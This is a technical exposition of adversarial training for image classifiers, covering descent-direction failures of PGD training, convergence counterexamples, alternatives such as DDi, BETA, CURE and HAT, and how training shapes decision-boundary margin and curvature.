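The dot product is the rate of change for one worst-case perturbation, and by the theorem, the worst-case loss changes at the largest of these rates. If there is only one worst-case perturbation, the worst-case loss has an ordinary gradient, equal to the gradient of the loss at that perturbed input. A small enough step in the opposite direction then lowers the worst-case loss, even though the update doesn't account for how the perturbation will change.

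In a corollary, Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that reversing the gradient at any single worst-case perturbation gives a descent direction, as long as the gradient isn't zero. They acknowledged that the theorem's assumptions do not hold exactly for their networks, because ReLU is not differentiable at zero and PGD finds only approximate maxima. But *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample showing that the corollary is false even when every assumption holds.

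The theorem guarantees that moving along the gradient g of one worst-case input raises the worst-case loss, because the maximum is at least ‖g‖². The opposite move would lower the loss on a smooth surface, but at a kink the loss can rise in both directions. Cevher (2023), in the lecture course *Mathematics of Data*, gives the example of the maximum of θδ for δ between −1 and 1, which is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives the same value. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update moves θ to the left, which raises |θ| just as a move to the right would.

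### When worst-case inputs tie

In Cevher's example, no step could have lowered the worst-case loss, because θ = 0 is already the minimum. A step can also fail when a better one exists. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and an image has two worst-case perturbations. Apart from a shared constant, the loss is u + 2v at the first perturbation and u − 2v at the second. At u = v = 0, the two losses are equal, and their gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2).

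| Change in (u, v) | First loss | Second loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against (1, 2): (−η, −2η) | −5η | +3η | +3η |
| Against (1, −2): (−η, +2η) | +3η | −5η | +3η |
| Along (−1, 0): (−η, 0) | −η | −η | −η |

A step against either gradient raises the worst-case loss by 3η. A smaller learning rate η reduces the increase but does not make the loss fall. A step along (−1, 0) lowers both losses, but the attack returns only one of the two inputs, and neither input's gradient lies along that direction.

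Near-ties cause the same problem at ordinary learning rates, though exact ties may be rare. If the first loss exceeds the second by h, there is only one worst-case input, and Danskin's theorem guarantees that a small enough step lowers the worst-case loss. In this example, the learning rate must be below h/3, so with a gap of 0.03, any learning rate above 0.01 raises the worst-case loss.

There is some evidence that different perturbations of the same image often reach nearly the same high loss. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly the same. The maxima lay about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget. Cevher also concludes, in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, that optimised perturbations are typically not unique. But two very different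 perturbations may produce similar gradients with respect to the weights, in which case a training step against one lowers the loss at both. The robust loss is also an average over many images, so a rise on one image can be offset by falls on others.

An attack that misses the maximum can cause a different failure. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case in which a suboptimal input gives a zero gradient, so training cannot proceed. This happens with Cevher's loss θδ if the attack gets stuck at δ = 0, because the gradient with respect to θ is δ. When θ ≠ 0, the true worst-case input would give a useful step.

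### Danskin's Descent Direction

Latorre and colleagues propose a method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes each update from several adversarial examples. As *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, DDi combines their weight gradients in a weighted average, with non-negative coefficients α₁, …, α_M that add up to one. The best step of a given length is the one for which the largest rate of change across the M examples is as low as possible. It points directly away from the shortest vector that such an average can produce:

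$$d^*=-\frac{g^*}{\|g^*\|},\qquad g^*=\text{the shortest vector of the form }\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,g_i .$$

In the two-weight example, a coefficient of α on the first gradient gives the average (1, 4α − 2). This average is shortest at α = ½, where it equals (1, 0), so the step goes along (−1, 0). If the shortest average is zero, as it is for the loss |θ| at θ = 0, no direction lowers the loss to first order. DDi needs several adversarial examples and several weight gradients for each update, and it can still miss a worst-case input that none of the attacks found.

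Latorre and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, DDi raised robust accuracy faster than PGD early in training and was more stable, in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation. Batch normalisation is a standard component that rescales a layer's outputs using their average and spread over the current batch. For networks with ReLU and batch normalisation, PGD training still performed better. They report this as a limitation and write that current theory cannot explain it. Both components fall outside the theorem's assumptions. ReLU has a kink, and batch normalisation makes the output for each image, and therefore its worst perturbation, depend on the other images in the batch.

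Cevher, who is also an author of the DDi paper, remarks in the lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. The two-weight example suggests a reason. After a step against (1, 2), the second input is the only worst case, so the next step goes against (1, −2) and takes the weights to (−2η, 0). The loss rises by 3η and then falls by 5η, for a net decrease of 2η, the same as with two steps along (−1, 0).

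With η = 0.1, the first step raises the loss by 0.3 but brings the weights closer to the better point (−1, 0), from a distance of 1 to about 0.92. More generally, for a convex loss, a small enough step against the gradient at any worst-case input moves the weights closer to every point with a lower worst-case loss. Training can therefore converge without lowering the loss at each step.

The losses of deep networks are not convex, so this explains only part of PGD's success. Mądry and colleagues based their confidence on training curves for MNIST and CIFAR-10, which showed the loss on adversarial examples falling steadily. But the loss can fall steadily over thousands of updates even if many of those updates raise the worst-case loss.

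### A dataset that outlasts any time budget

Steps that overshoot can also delay progress for a very long time, even with a convex loss and a perfect attack. Feng and Paudice prove this for logistic regression with a budget c in the maximum norm. For an example x with label y, which is +1 or −1, the robust loss has an exact formula:

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x\,+\,c\|w\|_1}\big),$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty term has a kink wherever a weight is zero, because the worst perturbation of that coordinate changes sign there. Training is plain gradient descent on the whole dataset with a constant step size η.

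Feng and Paudice prove that, for any budget c between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/c, there is a dataset on which the robust loss after T steps is still above a positive constant, whatever the step size. The constant depends only on c. If training continues forever on the same dataset, the loss rises from one step to the next infinitely often, even though a perfectly robust linear classifier exists for this dataset.

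The dataset has a single example, with label +1:

$$x=\Big(2,\ \tfrac1q,\ \ldots,\ \tfrac1q\Big),\qquad q=4T^2,\quad\text{with } q^2 \text{ small coordinates.}$$

Each small coordinate is below the budget, so the attack can reverse its sign. The best robust classifier therefore gives these coordinates zero weight and uses only the first coordinate. Gradient descent starts at zero, where the penalty's slope is zero by convention, so the first step makes the weight on each small coordinate slightly positive. The penalty then takes effect, and the second step pushes these weights far below zero. The third step pushes them back. With c = 1, T = 65 and η = 1, q is 16,900 and the first steps are as follows.

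| Step | First weight | Each small weight | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.00003 | 8,448.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.99991 | about 286 million |
| 3 | 3 | 0.00015 | 42,244.5 |

Each small weight has little effect alone, but the attack exploits all 286 million at once. In general, the first weight adds at most 4ηT to the score under attack within the time budget. When the step size η is large, the small weights together subtract at least ηcT²/2, which is more than eight times as much because T exceeds 64/c. When η is small, the first weight grows too slowly. If η is at most 1/(4T), the score under attack cannot exceed 1 after T steps, so the loss is at least 0.31.

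Feng and Paudice also prove that gradient descent with any constant step size eventually drives the robust loss to zero on every dataset that a linear classifier can separate under attack. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. This is compatible with the other theorem because the convergence theorem lets training run for as long as a given dataset requires, while the other fixes the number of steps first and then chooses a dataset large enough to require more. In the example above, the first weight keeps growing and eventually outweighs the swings in the others. The loss still rises at some steps, but these rises become smaller as it approaches zero.

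In ordinary logistic regression, the loss eventually stops rising with any constant step size, and a step size proportional to the number of steps T can bring it down to roughly 1/T². The theorem rules out both guarantees for adversarial training. The adversarial loss also rises between points where it is differentiable, so the rises are not an artefact of the convention at zero.

The construction is far from a realistic image dataset, though. T must exceed 32, so the smallest example it allows has about 19 million coordinates, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The theorem rules out a convergence rate that holds for all datasets, but it doesn't imply that training on photographs will stall.

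### Convergence guarantees

*Convergence and margin of adversarial training on separable data* (Papailiopoulos and three co-authors, 2019) gives a more favourable result for linear classifiers. If each round takes a gradient or stochastic gradient step on adversarial examples, training reaches a large margin in polynomially many rounds. It can take exponentially many if each round may instead choose any weights that minimise the loss on the examples so far. Gradient methods without adversarial examples can also need exponentially many steps, so adversarial training can be much faster than ordinary training on separable data. The polynomial bound would not conflict with Feng and Paudice's theorem if it depends on the number of coordinates, because the theorem's dataset has more than 16T⁴ coordinates for only T steps.

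Theorists have proved that adversarial training reaches a low robust loss on the training data if the neural network is wide enough. These proofs use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation for very wide networks in which the weights stay so close to their starting values that the output is almost linear in them. The cross-entropy loss is then nearly convex in the weights, so training steps can make progress even if some of them don't lower the loss. The first proofs required a particular initialisation and assumed an attack that always finds the worst perturbation. Later work allows any width and initialisation, and bounds the number of attack steps needed to get close to the worst perturbation.

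The first proofs require wide networks, which is consistent with the training failures that Liu and colleagues saw in their narrowest networks. But this requirement also limits what the proofs imply for ordinary networks, whose weights can move much further from their starting values.

### Batches, cycles and noisy gradients

In practice, each update uses only one batch of images, so a step that lowers the worst-case loss on that batch can raise it on the rest of the training set. *AT-Field* (2026) models these interactions between training images as a game. In a potential game, a single function measures the progress of all the players, so descent on that function cannot cycle. The paper proves that images in different batches can form a game without such a function, in which gradient descent produces cycles and the training loss may not converge. The proof shows only that such cycles can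 occur, and the steadily falling training curves of Mądry and colleagues suggest that they need not dominate.

Even without cycles, the gradient of a single batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all images. In *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022) found that the norm and variance of these gradients are both higher in adversarial training than in ordinary training. The usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, converges more slowly when the variance is high. The higher variance also makes it more likely that sampling noise accounts for part of the large gradients that Liu and colleagues found late in training.

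Dabouei and colleagues propose an optimiser called ENGM, which regulates how much each image contributes to the average gradient of its batch. In a plain average, a few images with very long gradients can determine the direction of the step. If three images have gradients of length 1 and a fourth has one of length 20, the fourth supplies 20/23 of the total length. They prove that ENGM's convergence rate does not depend on the variance of the gradients. Computing a separate weight gradient for every image takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, they use the length of each image's input gradient, which is faster to compute and which they observed to correlate with the length of its weight gradient.

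On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, ENGM improved the results of a wide range of adversarial training methods, reduced robust overfitting and made training less sensitive to its settings. Faster convergence is only one possible explanation for these gains. ENGM also changes how much individual images influence training, and therefore which images the network fits most closely, which could by itself affect performance on new data.

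### Separate losses for the attack and the training

The methods above try to minimise the min-max objective more reliably. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the objective itself. The real goal is to reduce the number of misclassified images, but this count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so training minimises the cross-entropy loss instead. This is reasonable for the learner because the cross-entropy loss, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the classification error, so lowering it limits the error. But the attack maximises the same bound, and it can raise the bound without causing any error.

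In an example from Cevher's lecture, a network has to recognise a dog among four classes. One perturbation gives the dog a probability of 0.49 and the cat 0.51, so the network is wrong, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.71. Another gives the dog 0.26 and the other classes 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, so the network is still right, but the loss is 1.35. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the second perturbation and misses the error. This cannot happen with two classes, where the loss rises exactly when the logit margin falls.

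The proposed method, BETA, changes the attack's objective. For each wrong class, it searches for the perturbation that most increases that class's logit relative to the true class's logit. It then picks the most successful of these perturbations, and the network trains on it with the usual cross-entropy loss. If the search were exact, it would find an adversarial example whenever one exists. The game is no longer zero-sum, because the attack maximizes a difference between logits while training minimizes the cross-entropy loss.

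This change doesn't repair the descent argument. Danskin's theorem requires the perturbation to maximise the loss that training minimises, and BETA's perturbation doesn't. The gradient at the perturbed input can therefore miss part of the change in the loss, even when the chosen perturbation is unique.

Robey and colleagues link the shared loss to robust overfitting, and Cevher states in a lecture that robust overfitting does not occur with BETA. The lecture gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, shown here as percentages for the best checkpoint and then the final one.

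| Training method | Clean | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 / 83.2 | 46.7 / 39.9 | 44.4 / 42.6 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6 / 81.4 | 47.9 / 42.3 | 43.3 / 41.3 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0 / 86.7 | 44.0 / 43.2 | 41.4 / 41.0 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 / 85.3 | 45.7 / 45.4 | 44.3 / 44.1 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 / 81.7 | 50.0 / 48.7 | 45.3 / 45.3 |

Robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 6.8 points between the best and final checkpoints with PGD training, but by only 0.3 points with ten-step BETA. With twenty-step BETA it fell by 1.3 points, so "no robust overfitting" is a slight overstatement. Under AutoPGD, the drop with PGD training was only 1.7 points, and the final PGD-trained network scored higher than it did under PGD-10, although AutoPGD is supposed to be the stronger attack. It is therefore uncertain how much overfitting BETA prevents.

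Preventing the drop also did little to raise the best robust accuracy. Early stopping would have selected the best checkpoint from PGD training. Under AutoPGD, the final network from ten-step BETA had 0.2 points lower robust accuracy than that checkpoint, but 1.6 points higher clean accuracy. BETA with 20 steps had 0.9 points higher robust accuracy than the checkpoint, but 2 points lower clean accuracy.

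On a ten-class dataset, BETA attacks nine wrong classes for each image, so its ten-step version takes 90 attack steps, while PGD takes ten. BETA and PGD therefore differ in both the loss they maximise and the amount of search they do. To attribute the result to the separate losses, one would need to compare BETA with a cross-entropy attack that has the same number of steps and restarts.

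## Where adversarial training places the decision boundary

Convergence results describe how fast the robust loss falls, not where the decision boundary ends up. Theorists can work out the boundary's final position exactly for linear classifiers, but for deep networks researchers have to estimate its shape and its distance from the data, mostly by attacking the network.

### The robust maximum-margin direction

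A linear classifier without a constant term predicts the sign of w·x, so its boundary passes through the origin at right angles to w. Only the direction of w affects the predictions. If the data are separable, many directions classify every training point correctly, and the logistic loss can approach zero as w grows along any of them. In ordinary training, gradient descent still turns w towards the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the closest training point as far from the boundary as possible in Euclidean distance.

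Feng and Paudice prove that adversarial training with a budget c in the maximum norm has a different limit, the robust maximum-margin direction:

$$u(c)=\arg\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\ \min_i\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le c}\ y_i\,w\cdot(x_i+\delta).$$

This is the ordinary maximum-margin direction for an enlarged dataset, in which each training point becomes a square (or a higher-dimensional cube) containing all its allowed perturbations. Perturbation size is measured in the maximum norm, but the distance from the squares to the boundary is still Euclidean.

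One example dataset has two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), both labelled +1, with a budget of 1/4. In ordinary training, the best direction is (2, 1)/√5, which points at the first point because it is closer to the origin. Under attack, if both weights are positive, the worst perturbation lowers both coordinates by 1/4 and moves the points to (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4). The second coordinate of the first point is now zero, so a positive weight on it no longer increases that point's margin, and a negative weight would reduce the margin of both points. The best direction is therefore (1, 0), and the boundary becomes vertical.

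| Direction | Euclidean distances of the two points | Maximum-norm distances |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, (2, 1)/√5 | 0.559 and 0.671 | 0.417 and 0.5 |
| Robust, (1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Adversarial training moves the boundary closer to both points in Euclidean distance, but further from the nearer point in the norm that the attack uses. The boundary turns gradually as the budget c grows. At c = 1/8 the direction is (3, 1)/√10, and between c = 1/4 and c = 1/2 it stays at (1, 0). In general, for a dataset with a single example, shrinking each coordinate of the example towards zero by c, and setting those smaller than c in magnitude to zero, gives the direction.

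The theorem holds for any constant step size, whereas an earlier proof by Li and colleagues needed step sizes that shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. After t steps, the gap between the current direction and its limit is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, which improves on the earlier bound of 1/√(ln t). On the two-point dataset, the gap divided by ln ln t / ln t tends to 1, so no faster rate can hold for all datasets.

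This convergence is very slow. A positive second weight still reduces the loss on the second point, so that weight keeps growing, roughly as 4 ln ln t, while the first grows as 4 ln t. By this estimate, the direction is still about 11 degrees from its limit after a million steps and 7 degrees after a trillion, while the ordinary direction is only 27 degrees from that limit. The theorem therefore gives the direction the boundary turns toward, but a real training run can stop well before the boundary reaches it.

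### Upper and lower bounds for deep networks

Attacks give only upper bounds on a deep network's margin. The straight line from an image to an adversarial example must cross the decision boundary, so the boundary is no further away than that example, as *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020) notes. A better attack might find a closer crossing.

A lower bound on an image's distance from the decision boundary requires a limit on how fast the logit margin can change. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, an image with logit margin q is at least q/L from the boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this bound to detect attacks. The two-pixel classifier from earlier has a logit margin of 0.294 and a constant slope of 13.4, so the bound equals the true distance, 5.6/255. A deep network is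 much steeper in some places than in others, so an L that holds everywhere can make the lower bound far too small.

Finding the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary is hard. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example within a given budget is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. They also computed exact distances for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared them with the best result from seven attacks, which overestimated the distance by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average. Nobody can run the same check on a large network.

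A single weak attack can give a very poor estimate of a point's distance to the decision boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that in networks trained well past their lowest test loss, points far from the boundary often had input gradients so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which made FGSM a poor way to measure distance.

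DeepFool, an attack designed to find small perturbations, approaches the boundary in steps. At each step it replaces the network's output scores with straight-line approximations at the current point, finds the nearest boundary of this simplified classifier, and moves there. For the correct class y and another class j, with scores f_y and f_j, the estimated distance to their shared boundary is

$$\frac{|f_j(x)-f_y(x)|}{\|\nabla f_j(x)-\nabla f_y(x)\|_2}.$$

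The attack moves towards the class with the smallest estimated distance and repeats until the prediction changes. On a linear classifier, one step gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### How the distance changes during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track these distances from epoch to epoch. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), and averaged the distance over 1,000 random images.

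In ordinary training, the boundary starts very close to the images, moves away during the first epoch, and then moves steadily closer, even late in training when the error hardly changes. The average distance is about the same for training and test images. Gradients that vanish late in training would make an attack overestimate the distance, so they are unlikely to explain this decrease.

This result need not contradict the linear theory, in which ordinary training pushes the boundary away from the data, because that theory concerns the distance to the closest point and Mickisch and colleagues measured the average distance. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) finds that training deep networks raises the minimum margin to achieve high accuracy but considerably lowers the average margin.

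Mickisch and colleagues trained adversarially by replacing half of each batch with PGD examples. On Fashion-MNIST, the average distance to the decision boundary stayed fairly high, with a slight decline that started later. On MNIST it rose slightly during training, and the Euclidean distance was nearly twice as large as with ordinary training, even though the attack used the maximum norm. In the two-point example the Euclidean distance shrank, so whether a gain in one norm carries over to another depends on the data.

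They use the contrast to argue that a lack of capacity does not explain the falling distances in ordinary training, since the same architectures can keep the boundary further away. They also doubt that overfitting is the cause, because the distances fall while the test error is still improving. They report no adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so the capacity argument applies only to the two easy datasets.

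Misclassified images lie much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, and they get closer as training continues, with or without adversarial examples. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the cross-entropy loss penalises these mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards them. This fits the finding that most images misclassified in one epoch had also been misclassified in the previous one. When the boundary finally passes such an image, the image becomes correctly classified but has a tiny margin, which lowers the average margin of correctly classified images. This explains only part of the decline in ordinary training, because other correctly classified images also get closer to the boundary. Xu and colleagues study how the boundary moves within a single update, which averages by epoch cannot show.

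### Lower curvature in the input

Adversarial training also changes how the loss varies around each image. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks that had been trained on clean images, using DeepFool examples. They fine-tuned for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Starting from trained networks let them separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training.

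Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the 3,072 input values, which is a different matrix from the weight Hessian that defines sharpness. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the curvature of its logits at a single point is zero and is not very informative. They therefore compared gradients at two points a small distance apart. A few eigenvalues were large before fine-tuning, and the curvature was much lower afterwards on both datasets.

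If the loss is nearly linear around an image, a single gradient step should find a perturbation that raises the loss almost as much as the worst one. The robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 4/255 fit this prediction.

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

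FGSM failed to find adversarial examples for more than a third of the images before fine-tuning, but for only about 4% afterwards. DeepFool also relies on linear approximations, so it probably overestimates the margin more for ordinary networks than for adversarially trained ones. If so, the true difference between their margins is larger than the measured one.

To explain why low curvature could increase the margin, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss around an image by a quadratic function. Let g be the loss gradient in the input, ν the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, u its direction, and Δ the rise in the loss needed to reach the boundary. The Euclidean distance r to the boundary then satisfies

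$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu\Delta}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)\ \le\ r\ \le\ \frac{|g\cdot u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu\Delta}{(g\cdot u)^2}}-1\right).$$

Both bounds fall as the curvature ν grows, and they are equal when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. In that case, with the slope and Δ both equal to 1, the distance is 1 without curvature, 0.5 at a curvature of 4 and 0.25 at a curvature of 24. On CIFAR-10, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 afterwards, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

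Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as the opposite. But the two claims are compatible, because upward curvature makes the loss rise faster from the same initial slope.

### Penalising curvature directly

Low curvature might be only a side effect of whatever makes adversarially trained networks robust. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced the curvature without training on adversarial examples. Their regulariser, CURE, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss ℓ:

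$$\ell(x)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\big\|^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|}.$$

The penalty compares the input gradient at the image with the gradient a distance h away, and is zero if they are the same. Penalising all 3,072 directions would take a lot of computation, but only a few have high curvature and the gradient tends to point towards them, so CURE checks a single direction. Fine-tuning lasts 20 epochs. The distance h rises from 0 to 1.5 over the first five, and γ is 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for the larger WideResNet. The penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack.

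The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent. The attack is 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 10-step PGD at 12/255 on SVHN.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | SVHN, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 / 0.0 | 94.6 / 0.0 | 96.3 / 0.9 |
| CURE | 81.2 / 36.3 | 83.1 / 41.4 | 91.1 / 28.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.4 / 43.7 | 87.3 / 45.8 | 93 / 33 |

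CURE achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training but falls 4 to 7 points short. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say the gap may come from effects that a quadratic approximation misses or from poorly chosen settings. They took the figures for adversarial training from earlier papers, so the training set-ups differ too.

The robustness doesn't seem to come from gradient masking. In tests that predate AutoAttack, the WideResNet's accuracy fell only to 41.1% against 100 steps of PGD and was 44.5% against a gradient-free attack.

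The experiment is good evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness rather than being only a by-product of adversarial training. It is weaker evidence for the claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that low curvature alone explains the robustness, because the penalty may also change the size of the gradient, which also affects the bounds on the distance to the decision boundary.

Later work controls curvature in other ways. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes an upper limit on the curvature of the whole network from its layers and penalises that limit during training. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) changes the activation function and reports a large reduction in robust overfitting.

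### The shape of the boundary itself

Rescaling the logits changes the curvature of the loss but not that of the decision boundary, so the two curvatures are different. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary directly for two ResNet architectures on CIFAR-10, around each of 100 test images that the networks classified correctly.

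For each image, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the prediction, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on, for up to 50 directions. They also sampled 100 random combinations of these directions and located the boundary along each. In most cases the boundary was not much further away along these combinations than along the original directions, as it would be if adversarial examples lay in isolated pockets. The distance grew smoothly and slowly as they added directions, so the boundary is close to an image across a large connected region.

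Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made its distance more even within the region studied. The perturbations became visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network, but only after the 50th for the ordinary one. Adversarial training also flattened the boundary, more so along adversarial directions than along random ones. Distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the architecture or test accuracy.

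However, the distances between the chosen directions may be too low, because Paiton and colleagues excluded boundary points outside the valid range of pixel values, and the excluded directions may be those in which the boundary is furthest away. In some cases, only 40% of the sampled directions remained for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

Paiton and colleagues also recorded which class lies on the other side of the decision boundary. After adversarial training, most images had a wider variety of classes nearby, and for every original class except birds and ships, the neighbouring classes were more evenly mixed. They interpret this as a loss of semantic information, since the neighbouring classes reflect similarity in meaning less closely.

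### Excess margin and helper examples

A larger margin than the perturbation budget requires adds no robustness at that budget and can reduce accuracy. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) find that adversarial training of deep networks increases the margin along certain adversarial directions more than is warranted, and they attribute part of the drop in clean accuracy to this increase.

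The two-point dataset shows how this can happen. The ordinary boundary is already robust, since it is at least 0.417 from both points in the maximum norm, well above the budget of 0.25. Adversarial training still rotates the boundary, because the logistic loss never reaches zero and a larger robust margin always lowers it slightly. The final classifier ignores the second coordinate, so it would misclassify a new point at (−0.1, 0.5) with label +1, which the ordinary classifier would label correctly.

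For linear classifiers with many dimensions and many data points, *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2025) derives exactly which directions in the data involve a larger trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds examples with deliberately wrong labels. For an image x with adversarial perturbation δ, the helper example is x + 2δ, twice as far from x along the same line. Its label is the class that a separate network, trained only on clean images, predicts for the adversarial example. HAT still trains the network to keep its prediction at x + δ, but to predict the other class at x + 2δ. With a budget of 8/255, this encourages the boundary to cross the line between 8/255 and 16/255 from the image, instead of moving further out. In the example settings for CIFAR-10, the helper term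 has a weight of 0.5, compared with 2.5 for the term that keeps predictions stable under attack.

The code page for the method, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, lists these results without additional training data:

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 84.9% | 49.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 12/255 | 79.3% | 33.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 93.1% | 52.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 8/255 | 52.6% | 18.1% |

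Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in clean accuracy with no loss of robustness, and a better trade-off between the two than existing defences. As a rough comparison, the ResNet18 that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant budget of 8/255 reached 81.4% clean accuracy, 3.5 points below HAT. The helper examples may account for only part of that difference, because the two set-ups also differ in other ways.

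## How the decision boundary moves during training, and methods that steer it

Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from images on average. But the boundary can still move closer to many individual images, including some whose predicted class an attack can already change. To check whether this happens, Xu and colleagues derived a formula for how fast a weight update moves the boundary relative to a single image.

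### The speed of the boundary

Let x be a correctly classified image and φ(x, θ) its logit margin at weights θ. The formula treats training as continuous motion of the weights with velocity θ′, which for gradient descent is the negative gradient of the training loss. Let x̂ be the boundary point closest to x. The margin R is the distance from x to x̂, and the speed s is the rate at which R changes, so s is positive when the boundary is moving away from x.

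As the weights change, x̂ moves but stays on the boundary, so its logit margin stays at zero. Differentiating over training time gives

$$\nabla_x\phi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot \hat x' + \nabla_\theta\phi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\theta' = 0 .$$

The first term is the change in the logit margin due to the movement of the point, and the second is the change due to the weights. Because x̂ is the closest boundary point, the logit margin there falls in proportion to any increase in distance from x, at a rate equal to its steepness. The first term is therefore −s times the steepness, and solving for s gives

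$$s=\frac{\nabla_\theta\phi(\hat x,\theta)\cdot\theta'}{\|\nabla_x\phi(\hat x,\theta)\|_q}.$$

The denominator is the Euclidean norm of the input gradient for Euclidean distance, and the sum of the absolute values of its components for the maximum norm. The maximum norm is not differentiable everywhere, so it needs a separate proof, which gives the same formula.

The numerator measures how fast the update raises the logit margin at x̂. If it is positive, the network starts to classify x̂ correctly, so the boundary moves further out. The speed is large when the logit margin rises quickly or is nearly flat in the input, since a small change in a flat function shifts its zero a long way. The speed is negative when the update lowers the logit margin at x̂. This can happen because training computes the update from the perturbed images of a whole batch, which usually don't include x̂.

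The formula also holds for a boundary point that is only locally the closest, which is often all that an attack finds. It fails if that piece of the boundary disappears, in which case the speed typically goes to infinity.

In a one-dimensional classifier, an update can have opposite effects on two vulnerable images. Suppose the score is wx − b, positive for class A, with w = 10 and b = 5, so the boundary is at 0.5. The training set has two class A images at 0.52 and one class B image at 0.48. All three have a margin of 0.02, below the perturbation budget of 0.03. The attack moves the class A images to 0.49 and the class B image to 0.51, so the classifier misclassifies all three.

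Gradient descent on the average logistic loss changes w at a rate of 0.082 and b at a rate of −0.175. At the boundary point, the score therefore rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.082 + 0.175 = 0.216. Dividing by the steepness, 10, gives a speed of 0.0216 for class A and −0.0216 for class B. The table shows one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Images | Margin before | Margin after | Robust loss before | Robust loss after |
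|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of class A | 0.0200 | 0.0222 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| One of class B | 0.0200 | 0.0178 | 0.744 | 0.756 |

The average robust loss falls from 0.744 to 0.741, but the margin of the class B image shrinks by about a tenth. If w and b were twice as large, the same changes in them would move the boundary half as far.

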